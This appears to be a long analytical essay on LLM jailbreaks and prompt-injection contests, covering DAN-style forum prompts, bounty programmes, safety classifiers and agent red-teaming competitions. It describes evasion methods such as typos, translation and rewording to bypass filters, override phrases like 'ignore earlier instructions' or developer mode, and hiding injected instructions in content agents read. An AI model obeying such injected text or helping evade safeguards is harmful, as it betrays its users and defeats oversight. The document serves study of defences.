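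About 90% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these clusters involved two accounts and two sources and lasted 42 days, while the 11 larger clusters involved 24 accounts and seven sources and lasted 208 days.

DAN and its close variants form one of the large clusters. In another, people told ChatGPT to ignore its earlier instructions, claimed that it was in a special developer mode, pointed out that its knowledge was out of date, and insisted that it answer anyway. These prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the DAN cluster. In a third, people asked for two replies to every question, one from ChatGPT and one from a character who always gave the opposite view. In other clusters, people set the request in an invented world or claimed that the conversation was exempt from the usual rules.

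### Spreading prompts and keeping them secret

Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord, and they reached websites an average of 23 days later. From September, websites supplied more than 75% of the new jailbreaks. Two of the large clusters appeared only on FlowGPT, where people had begun to package a jailbreak with a model so that visitors didn't have to paste anything. Other sites declined, and JailbreakChat, where users voted on how well each prompt worked, stopped updating after May.

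Some users tried to keep their prompts from spreading. One large cluster of prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach a website and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found comments in which people asked one another not to repost the prompts in public, to avoid detection. Cheat developers keep a good cheat among a few customers for the same reason.

The 23-day average therefore covers only prompts that leaked. Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers through a public directory, so more secretive groups would not be in the data. A prompt could also have circulated in such a group for weeks before its first recorded appearance.

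### What happened when OpenAI patched the model

To measure how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, such as fraud and malware. They took five prompts from each large cluster, 55 in all, and asked every question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 queries per model. They counted a query as a success if the model answered the question instead of refusing or evading it. The success rates below are the percentages of queries that succeeded.

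GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, including 97% of those about political lobbying. Of the questions about illegal activity, it answered 5% without a jailbreak, 52% with an average one and 100% with the best.

They then repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5, and also tried 129 prompts from smaller clusters.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large clusters: average (best prompt) | Small clusters: average (best prompt) |
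|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% (99.8%) | 64.4% (100%) |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% (99.7%) | 61.4% (100%) |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% (47.7%) | 16.2% (86.7%) |

The June version made almost no difference, but on the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts from large clusters (71%) fell below 10%. A plain question now got an answer four times as often as one with an average jailbreak attached.

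The rate without a jailbreak stayed the same, so OpenAI had apparently not made the model more cautious about the questions themselves. When Shen and colleagues attached the blocked prompts to harmless questions, such as "What is 1 + 1?", the model refused those too. They suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts regardless of the question.

If so, a user might get past it by making the prompt look less familiar. Shen and colleagues tried this in several ways.

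| Change to the prompt | Average success | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Typos in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Typos in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Typos in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Rewording by a language model (two methods) | 37.6% and 35.9% | 68.7% and 71.4% |

Random typos in 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Spammers had used a similar trick 20 years earlier, misspelling drug names to get past filters. The average prompt gained less, and did worse with typos in 10% of its words than in 5%, perhaps because the model had more trouble understanding it. But attackers only need the best prompt. They could typically beat a prompt's original success rate by trying fewer than ten altered versions, and no more than about three for the best prompts.

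An attacker could make those changes in a few minutes, but the version that blocked most of the prompts came eight months after the March version. This comparison may be unfair to OpenAI, because Shen and colleagues tested frozen versions of the model offered to software developers, and the company could have changed the ChatGPT website in between.

### How far this resembles evolution

People copied prompts, changed them and kept some of the results, so the process resembles evolution. The copying is easy to see in the clusters, but it is harder to tell which changes mattered and why some prompts lasted.

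Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, took one of the most effective prompts in their collection of 448 and altered one part at a time. Changing the AI character's name had hardly any effect, which fits their observation that many versions of DAN differ only in the name and work about equally well. Removing the statements that the character had no morals, or that it must never refuse, cut the success rate by almost half. Shortening these statements reduced it less. Much of the variety on the forums therefore made little difference, but the constant repetition within prompts did seem to help.

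The average jailbreak prompt that Shen and colleagues collected had 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as an ordinary prompt, and the average rose over the year. It peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updates to ChatGPT. Attackers may have been adding material to get past new safeguards, but three peaks in one year are weak evidence. The prompts could also have grown because people who copy a text tend to add more than they cut.

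Both studies found a weak positive correlation between prompt length and success, 0.26 for Yu and colleagues and 0.16 for Shen and colleagues on the same measure. Only the first was statistically significant, but Shen and colleagues appear to have used only their 55 main prompts, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.16 from chance.

Forum users could also choose among prompts using votes and comments, and the comments on a new jailbreak were often about whether it worked. On the March version of GPT-3.5, widely copied prompts were only slightly better on average than obscure ones, with success rates of 68.5% and 64.4%. The gap should have been much larger if users mainly kept what worked best. But excellent prompts were more common among the widely copied ones, with 27% of prompts from large clusters succeeding more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of those from small clusters.

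So there was some selection for success, but other things must have mattered too. Someone who wants a rude chatbot may choose a prompt for its style, and one of the large clusters consists of prompts that demand swearing in every sentence. A user who has found a prompt that works on most questions has little reason to keep looking. Users also had more time to copy a prompt that appeared early on a busy forum, whatever its merits.

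Patches are the most obvious selection pressure. Shen and colleagues suggest that they may have ended the spread of DAN, but the dates don't fit very well. The last prompt in the DAN cluster appeared on 11 October, almost four weeks before the November version came out, and five other large clusters had also ended by then. Prompts from the large clusters still succeeded 67% of the time on the June version. Unless OpenAI had already patched the ChatGPT website, people seem to have dropped these prompts while they still worked, perhaps because they got bored or found something they liked better. The DAN character also lasted longer than its cluster, since its name is among the most distinctive words of another cluster that continued until 29 November.

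People kept adding prompts to five of the large clusters after the November version came out, though most of the prompts tested from the large clusters failed on it. Some may have been using other models, and others may not have noticed the failures, like the spammers who were still using outdated methods in 2010.

Obscurity may have protected some prompts. After the November update, the best prompt from a small cluster still worked 87% of the time, compared with 48% for the best from a large one. Three prompts from small clusters stayed above 80%, two of them from Discord. OpenAI would have had more chances to notice a prompt with dozens of copies. But Shen and colleagues tested more than twice as many prompts from small clusters, so they were more likely to find an unusually good one among them.

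The clusters don't show how the prompts descended from one another. Two similar prompts may both be copies of a third that nobody recorded. If someone rewrites a prompt's idea in new words, the new version will count as unrelated. Above all, people post only what they think is worth posting, so their failed attempts leave no trace. A prompt on Reddit looks the same whether it was the author's first idea or came after 200 failed attempts.

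### Writing a jailbreak alone

Yu and colleagues did see people fail. They asked 92 people who had used ChatGPT to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples, and participants could not talk to each other. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, each in a new conversation.

Half of the participants had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or lower out of 10 and were called "novices". The other half had rated theirs at 6 or higher and were called "experts". Yu and colleagues scored every response for detail. The experts tended to get more detailed stories and to succeed more often, sometimes with several different approaches. Some novices never succeeded, but others got detailed stories despite having no experience.

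Experience mostly helped people avoid wasted attempts. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. After a refusal, 21 of the novices made small additions, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but these also failed. Experts were more likely to start with a known method, and 41 of them imitated existing jailbreaks, often reusing names such as DAN.

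The novices had a wider range of ideas. Several thought of telling the model that the story would keep somebody safe, for example by teaching people to recognise fake news. Yu and colleagues had not seen this approach in their collection, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed story. The experts had learned from the forums what worked, which may have made them less likely to look elsewhere. A crowd of novices and experts can benefit from both if the novices post what they find.

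The study covered one request and one model from 2023, and few of the experts rated themselves 8 or higher. Half of the participants in each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and they did not do significantly better than the rest. But with 46 people who had ChatGPT and 46 who didn't, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The participants made at least 766 failed attempts, or more than eight each. If forum users fail as often, the 1,405 prompts that Shen and colleagues collected are a small fraction of the prompts those users tried.

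Most of the failed prompts could also be made to work. Yu and colleagues built a program in which one language model reworded a failed prompt and another graded the response, for up to 100 rounds. It turned 729 of the 766 failures into prompts that produced a fake news story. The 37 that never worked were mostly bare requests of one or two sentences. One participant had already set up a similar loop during the study, copying GPT-3.5's replies into ChatGPT and asking it to improve the next attempt. Most people give up on a prompt long before 100 revisions, so they probably abandon many that could have worked.

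### Claude Fable 5 and the technique nobody can copy

In 2023, filters outside the model did little to stop shared jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues added three such filters to GPT-3.5, and the best lowered the jailbreaks' average success rate by only nine percentage points. By 2026, Anthropic relied heavily on such filters, which it calls classifiers, to protect Claude Fable 5, a language model it released on 9 June. A classifier may block the reply even when a jailbreak gets the model to answer.

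*Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that an attacker known as Pliny the Liberator got past Claude Fable 5's filters in less than 48 hours and extracted cyberattack manuals and chemical processes. Europa Press describes Pliny as a cybersecurity researcher, so Pliny may not count as an amateur, but nobody needs inside access to attack a public model.

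Later on 12 June, the day of that report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sister model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic gives another reason for the ban, although the timing suggests that Pliny was the cause. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it understood the government to be worried about a particular jailbreak, which Anthropic had seen used to find a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes that jailbreak to researchers at Amazon and does not mention Pliny.

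The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

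Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, so a jailbreak may get a request through that margin without getting anything dangerous out of the model. A more serious jailbreak would produce a particular kind of harmful output, and the worst would be a universal jailbreak that unlocked a whole class of harmful outputs. Before the release, Anthropic, outside firms and the US and UK governments had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards, and Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

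The results could be both "cyberattack manuals" and minor, because a manual may contain nothing that a weaker model wouldn't also provide. Each side also has a reason to favor its own description. A jailbreaker gets more attention for a spectacular result, and Anthropic wanted to resume selling its model. Anthropic's explanation covers the software flaws in detail but doesn't address the chemical processes.

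The 48-hour figure is also hard to interpret. It is how long the fastest attacker to announce a success took, and nobody knows how many others tried and failed in that time, or how many queries Pliny needed. With so many people trying a new model at once, one of them can succeed quickly even if the safeguards are very good. Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not yet possible.

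Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four things: how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they work for, how little effort they take to use, and how easy they are to find. By this standard, DAN was very easy to find and use, but the model it unlocked couldn't do much damage. Forums raise the last two scores in particular, because their members turn a fiddly technique into something that works on the first try and post it where anyone can see it.

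In July, Pliny announced another technique but withheld the details. The people on Discord who asked others not to repost their prompts also tried to keep a method private, but still shared it within the group. When an attacker shares a technique with nobody, other people can't shorten it, adapt it or try it on other models. The technique may also work for longer, because the model's owner has no published text to train a classifier on. The owner can still search its own records for suspicious conversations. Pliny may have wanted to prevent misuse, to avoid a patch, or both.

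When a technique is announced without its details, outsiders also can't test whether it works. In 2023, by contrast, Shen and colleagues could run a forum's prompts thousands of times and found that some hardly worked. Anthropic has meanwhile opened a private channel for security researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, so that it can fix them before other attackers learn how they work.

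## Anthropic's jailbreak bounties and public challenge

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people tried and failed to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 before Pliny announced a success. But in 2025 the company published comparable figures for two tests of its classifiers: a paid bounty for invited participants and a week-long challenge open to anyone.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic calls its filters *constitutional classifiers* because it trains them from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. The constitution for chemical weapons lists buying restricted chemicals as forbidden and explaining school chemistry as permitted. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model without safety training writes many example requests and answers of both kinds. Software then translates and rewords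 these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.

Anthropic trains two models on these examples. One screens what the user sends, and the other checks the main model's answer as it is written and stops the answer as soon as it looks too likely to be harmful. If a new danger comes up, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to sell. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Some of those prompts were designed to get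 past classifiers, but the list was fixed, so the test didn't measure how well the system resists people who change their prompts after a refusal.

### The two tests

| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | 3–10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242–7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Attempts | 113 jailbreak reports | Over 300,000 chats |
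| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Participants who got through them all | None | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

For the bounty, Anthropic chose participants from 800 applicants, who ranged from professors and experienced testers to keen newcomers. Participants tried to get the strict prototype to answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it had at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. Participants could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer.

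Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions. One seemed to contain answers to all ten, but only because a programming error let the model keep generating for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged its answer.

Many of the best reports had exploited the grading. A language model awarded points for each expected fact, so some participants got the target model to write very long answers that were likely to include some of them. Others reworded a question until it was nearly harmless and still collected points for the reply. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. The reinforcement-learning attacker similarly exploited its scoring by repeating a string.

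The public challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader judged answers as participants progressed. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so its count of participants apparently leaves out anyone who failed there.

On average, each participant sent nearly 900 messages, at a rate of about 81 an hour. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of the four, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline one, which needed substantial changes for some questions and worked on the last only when the attacker supplied parts of the answer. The most successful strategies included codes, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, all of which would have been familiar on the forums.

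Anthropic offered no money until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The prizes may have kept people trying long enough to succeed, but the four who succeeded might have done so without them.

### One method for every question

Someone who pastes DAN into a chatbot usually wants one answer and doesn't care if the prompt fails on other questions, but Anthropic was worried about people who need many answers. Making a chemical weapon takes a series of steps, and an untrained person would need reliable, detailed help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each of ten steps, and the chances are independent, the probability of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The 60% matches the best participant in the bounty, who got six fully detailed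 answers out of ten across all reports. Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation, but only as an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

Requiring one method for every question slows down each iteration, because a person who changes a prompt to get the seventh question answered has to check that it still works on the first six. The hardest question also limits how many reports can meet the requirement. In the bounty, over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so at most four of the 85 valid reports could have been universal.

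A trick that works on only one question is therefore of little use, so attackers have to look for a general way to hide the subject from the classifiers. Such methods tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of difficult science questions right, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under the other.

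The bounty paid for partial success, which gave participants a reason to report incomplete jailbreaks, and it told them which answers had passed, so they could improve on those attempts. The levels in the public challenge had much the same effect. If only complete success had counted in the bounty, participants would have been like an algorithm that receives only a pass-or-fail score.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The bounty's results partly support this. At least four reports answered each of the ten questions, so if the participants had pooled their reports, they would have had an answer to every question with at least half the normal detail. Sharma and colleagues combined only reports from the same participant,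 whereas a forum would also combine reports from different participants. However, some of the answers had earned their points by being long, and a beginner would have trouble telling which parts were correct.

### Hours per universal jailbreak

The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, or two if the borderline case counts. The bounty produced none in 4,720 hours.

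The successes are too few to show which system was harder to break, even before allowing for the different questions and rules. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random at a steady rate, finding one in 3,700 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of between about 660 and 146,000 hours per jailbreak. Finding none in 4,720 hours suggests an average of more than about 1,600 hours, so the two ranges largely overlap.

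The rate is unlikely to be steady because participants' skill varies so much. If only a few of them could have succeeded, everyone else's hours add to the total without making a success more likely. Anthropic could have doubled the total hours, and made the classifiers look twice as strong, by attracting twice as many beginners.

Participants were also self-selected. Pay averaged about $20 an hour in the bounty and $15 in the public challenge, which is poor for skilled work, and most people got nothing. Some of the best attackers may therefore not have entered. But people who enjoy jailbreaking were probably the most likely to enter, and they may be better at it than most criminals.

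Participants could see their progress, which probably made the search more efficient. People stuck on the second level could give up and those on the seventh had good reason to continue, so more of the hours went to people with a chance of winning. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no grader and could check a set of instructions only by trying to follow them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so early discoveries were still useful days later.

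The 3,700 hours is the combined time of all participants, including those who failed. Even someone who worked 16 hours a day for the whole week would have spent only 112 hours. Cunningham and colleagues report that in later tests of similar classifiers, four universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours each, according to the people who found them. That average excludes the time of people who failed. A skilled attacker deciding whether to try would care more about the 27 hours, while a company estimating how much probing its model will survive needs the total across all participants.

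### Later classifiers and larger prizes

Those later tests revealed a weakness in using separate input and output classifiers. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless text, so that the input classifier didn't detect it, and have the model answer in a code that the output classifier couldn't interpret without the request. Anthropic then tried a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the request and answer together. This took 50% more compute, so the company added a less compute-intensive classifier to screen every conversation first and pass on only the suspicious ones.

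The final version makes the first check with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% more computation. Over a month of real traffic, it refused 0.05% of queries.

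Cunningham and colleagues tested each version through bounties with eight questions. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
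| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain than it looks in the table. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The final system also got only 1,736 hours of testing, less than half as much as in the public challenge. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but outside experts found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

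Anthropic had also raised the maximum reward from $25,000 to $35,000, cut the rewards for methods that answered fewer questions, and added a bonus for especially detailed answers. It had given participants practice questions with the grading criteria too. These changes directed the search towards universal jailbreaks, so the lack of any against the last two systems is a little more impressive than it would have been under the old rules.

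OpenAI has run similar bounties with a stricter condition. Anthropic accepts a method that the attacker adapts to each question, but OpenAI's *Testing universal jailbreaks for biorisks in ChatGPT Agent* asked for one prompt that would get all ten questions answered, each in a new chat. It offered $25,000 for that and $10,000 for the first team to get them all answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept those terms. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the questions to five and no longer listed a prize for using several prompts, though OpenAI could still make smaller awards.

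In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. A reward gives some indication of how hard a defence is to beat, but it is less reliable than the price of a solved CAPTCHA, because sellers have accepted that price, while the reward is only a buyer's offer. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so any method they find is unlikely to reach a forum.

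OpenAI also uses automated searches. According to its safety report for *GPT-5.6*, the company used over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to look for universal jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against constitutional classifiers.

### How long experts need

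The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. For the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method. The later system required a new method and took over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

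These times are far shorter than the thousands of hours in Anthropic's tests, partly because they cover only skilled professionals, who also drew on what their team had learned from earlier models. The institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice could use the ten-minute method as soon as someone posted it.

The 40-fold increase doesn't apply to AI models in general. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies reports that experts needed five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse but only ten minutes to get past those on other harmful subjects. Companies work hardest to protect against the worst dangers. The institute found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. It has broken every system it has tested.

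In the spring of 2026, the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That jailbreak was for cyberattacks, so the time isn't directly comparable with the seven hours for biology. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, says that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before that model's release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones reported to it, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

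Models' resistance to jailbreaks can vary more between companies than between years. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports trying to jailbreak four models under identical conditions. It failed with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for less than $300 each. An attacker who can choose between models has no reason to spend tens of hours on the best-defended one unless it can do something the others can't.

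### Retraining after a few examples

A company that can't stop every jailbreak can try to shorten how long each one works. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender could learn from a single example. They gave the defence one successful attack from each of six published jailbreak methods. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each attack, aimed at other forbidden requests, and the researchers used these to retrain a classifier that screens inputs.

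The retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same six methods by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions that the classifier had not seen, such as ones with a different code or extra misspellings, success fell by a factor of more than 15. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% when the classifier learned only from the original examples, and about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose.

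The defender used software to copy and vary a working prompt, which is what people on forums do. But Peng and colleagues had chosen the altered versions in advance. Like the simulated spammer who kept using an old list of good words, their attackers never responded to the retrained classifier. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks around it. In Anthropic's experience with Fable 5, by contrast, the new classifier did increase refusals of harmless requests.

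The company also has to notice the first success. Peng and colleagues assume that it can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, which is too late if one answer is enough to do serious damage. The company has more time if the attacker needs help with many steps, and repeated attempts to find a jailbreak may also expose the attacker. At the public challenge's rate of 81 messages an hour, 27 hours of work on a universal jailbreak would mean about 2,200 messages, many of which the classifiers would block. Anthropic says that outside a contest it could investigate users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

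## Prize competitions against AI agents

In the jailbreak bounties, people tried to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot. An *agent* is a model that can also act, for example by sending email, running code or buying things, so an attacker can try to get it to do something harmful.

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. It is *indirect* when the attacker hides the text in something the model reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three soup recipes, and the author of one has added a line telling AI assistants to end their replies with a poem about leeks. The injection has worked if the agent's reply ends with the poem. A criminal could use the same method to request a copy of the user's email.

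The recipe's author would probably never hear about the poem. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page doesn't know which agents read it or what their users had asked for. An attacker who receives a stolen file knows the attack worked, but can't tell a failed attack from a page that no agent visited. Attackers can practise on their own copy of a popular agent, much as spammers sent test messages to their own webmail accounts, but the victim's agent may have different instructions and tools.

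A contest removes most of this uncertainty. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs many of the largest ones. In the rules for *Agent Red Teaming*, a 2025 contest, the company promised entrants instant verdicts from AI judges "so you can refine your attacks". Entrants also knew exactly what the agent had to do for an attack to count.

### Two games from 2023

HackAPrompt had ten levels. In each, the model's prompt set an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence, and left a gap for the player's text. The player had to make the model produce a specific phrase or reveal a hidden key. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) report in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* that over 2,800 people wrote more than 600,000 prompts for three models. A practice page showed players the full prompt with their text inserted, the model's reply and the number of tokens.

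Players solved nine levels within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emoji and may have no solution. It attracted fewer attempts, and Schulhoff and colleagues suspect that people gave up because they couldn't make gradual progress.

In the game Tensor Trust, players wrote instructions for a language model to guard a pretend bank account, and tried to get into other players' accounts by persuading the model to let them in. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) initially released 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences in *Tensor Trust*. Players could read every attack on their own account, along with the model's reply and the amount stolen, so they could learn attacks that others had used against them.

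Tactics spread in waves. Most players began by simply asking for access. Many then adopted a particular role-play, and later a rare token that GPT-3.5 handled badly. Top players kept using the same attacks on weakly defended accounts until Toyer and colleagues restricted attacks on lower-ranked players, for example by banning vowels.

### Contests with agents

Gray Swan's 2025 contest ran from 8 March to 6 April. Entrants attacked 22 code-named models in 44 simulated settings, in which the model acted as, for example, a clerk with access to medical records or an assistant that could delete calendar entries. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded, including many against each model.

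Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, which entrants typed into the chat. Gray Swan had assigned different tasks to each kind of attack, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. But the difference was larger among tasks that required a forbidden action, where indirect attacks succeeded in 36.8% of sessions and direct attacks in 4.2%. One plausible reason is that a direct attacker has to ask for the forbidden thing as the user, whereas an indirect attacker can disguise it as a step in a job the user wants done.

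At the end of 2025, Gray Swan held a contest for indirect attacks only. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and also conceal the attack from the user. 464 people made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers broke all 13 models and that more capable models were not consistently harder to break.

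These rates probably overstate the danger from a single attempt in the real world, because entrants could read the whole conversation around their text and the organisers asked for filters outside the models to be switched off. However, a criminal can leave the same text where thousands of agents will read it, so even a rate of 0.5% could produce many victims.

### What counts as an attempt

The two contests' published success rates are not directly comparable, because the 27.1% is per session and the 0.5% to 8.5% is per attempt. A person who fails three times and then succeeds in the same session has a success rate of 25% per attempt but 100% per session.

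Gray Swan (2025) also reported success rates per attempt for the spring contest, which ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% depending on the model and were about 3.5% overall. The overall rate per session was 12.7%. If both rates count the same 62,000 successes, there were about 490,000 sessions, averaging between three and four attempts each. The later contest's overall rate per attempt was 3.2%, so the two contests look much more alike on this measure.

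The success rate changes again if it counts only attempts that reached the final judge. In the later contest, a program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent had kept the attack hidden. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts passed the first check, and about 53% of those seem to have passed the second, for an overall success rate of about 8.5% (0.16 × 0.53).

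| Model | Success per attempt | Success per attempt that reached the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% |

Gemini's rate is 17 times Opus's in the first column but only about twice Opus's in the second. Opus did better mainly because it rarely took the harmful action at all.

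HackAPrompt shows a larger effect of the same kind. Only 7.7% of prompts on the practice page worked, compared with 83.2% of contest entries, because people had usually tested their entries first. Collections of contest entries, like those of forum posts, leave out most failures.

### Yield per attempt and per person

| Contest | People | Attempts | Attempts per person | Successes per 100 attempts |
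|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt practice page | over 2,800 | 560,161 | about 200 | 7.7 |
| Tensor Trust, to February 2024 | 3,244 | 415,644 | about 130 | 7.9 |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | about 900 | 3.5 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 272,000 | about 590 | 3.2 |

The targets and rules differed too much for the last column to show that models had become safer. The averages also hide large differences between people. In the late 2025 contest, the 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, and the 50 most successful had about 88% of the successes.

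If these were the same 50 people, they averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while everyone else averaged about 80 attempts and 2.5 successes. Both groups would have succeeded at about the same rate per attempt. In the Dota 2 Arena, however, a few skilled teams won repeatedly and most teams never won. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the most active attackers may have spent more of their attempts on the hardest models.

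In the spring contest, the top ten people had 8,955 successes between them, about 14% of the total. Five of them tied on 924. Since 924 is 44 × 21, they had probably broken every combination of task and model that counted towards the ranking and reached the maximum score.

For most of the late 2025 contest, the success rate of attacks on each model stayed roughly constant, even after thousands of attempts.

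*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports a different pattern in 35 public *bug bounties*, programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in ordinary software. The number of bugs found in a programme grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of participants, so twice as many participants found about 2.14 times as many bugs. But the frequency with which one person found a k-th bug in the same programme fell as k^−1.85, so a tenth find was about 70 times rarer than a first.

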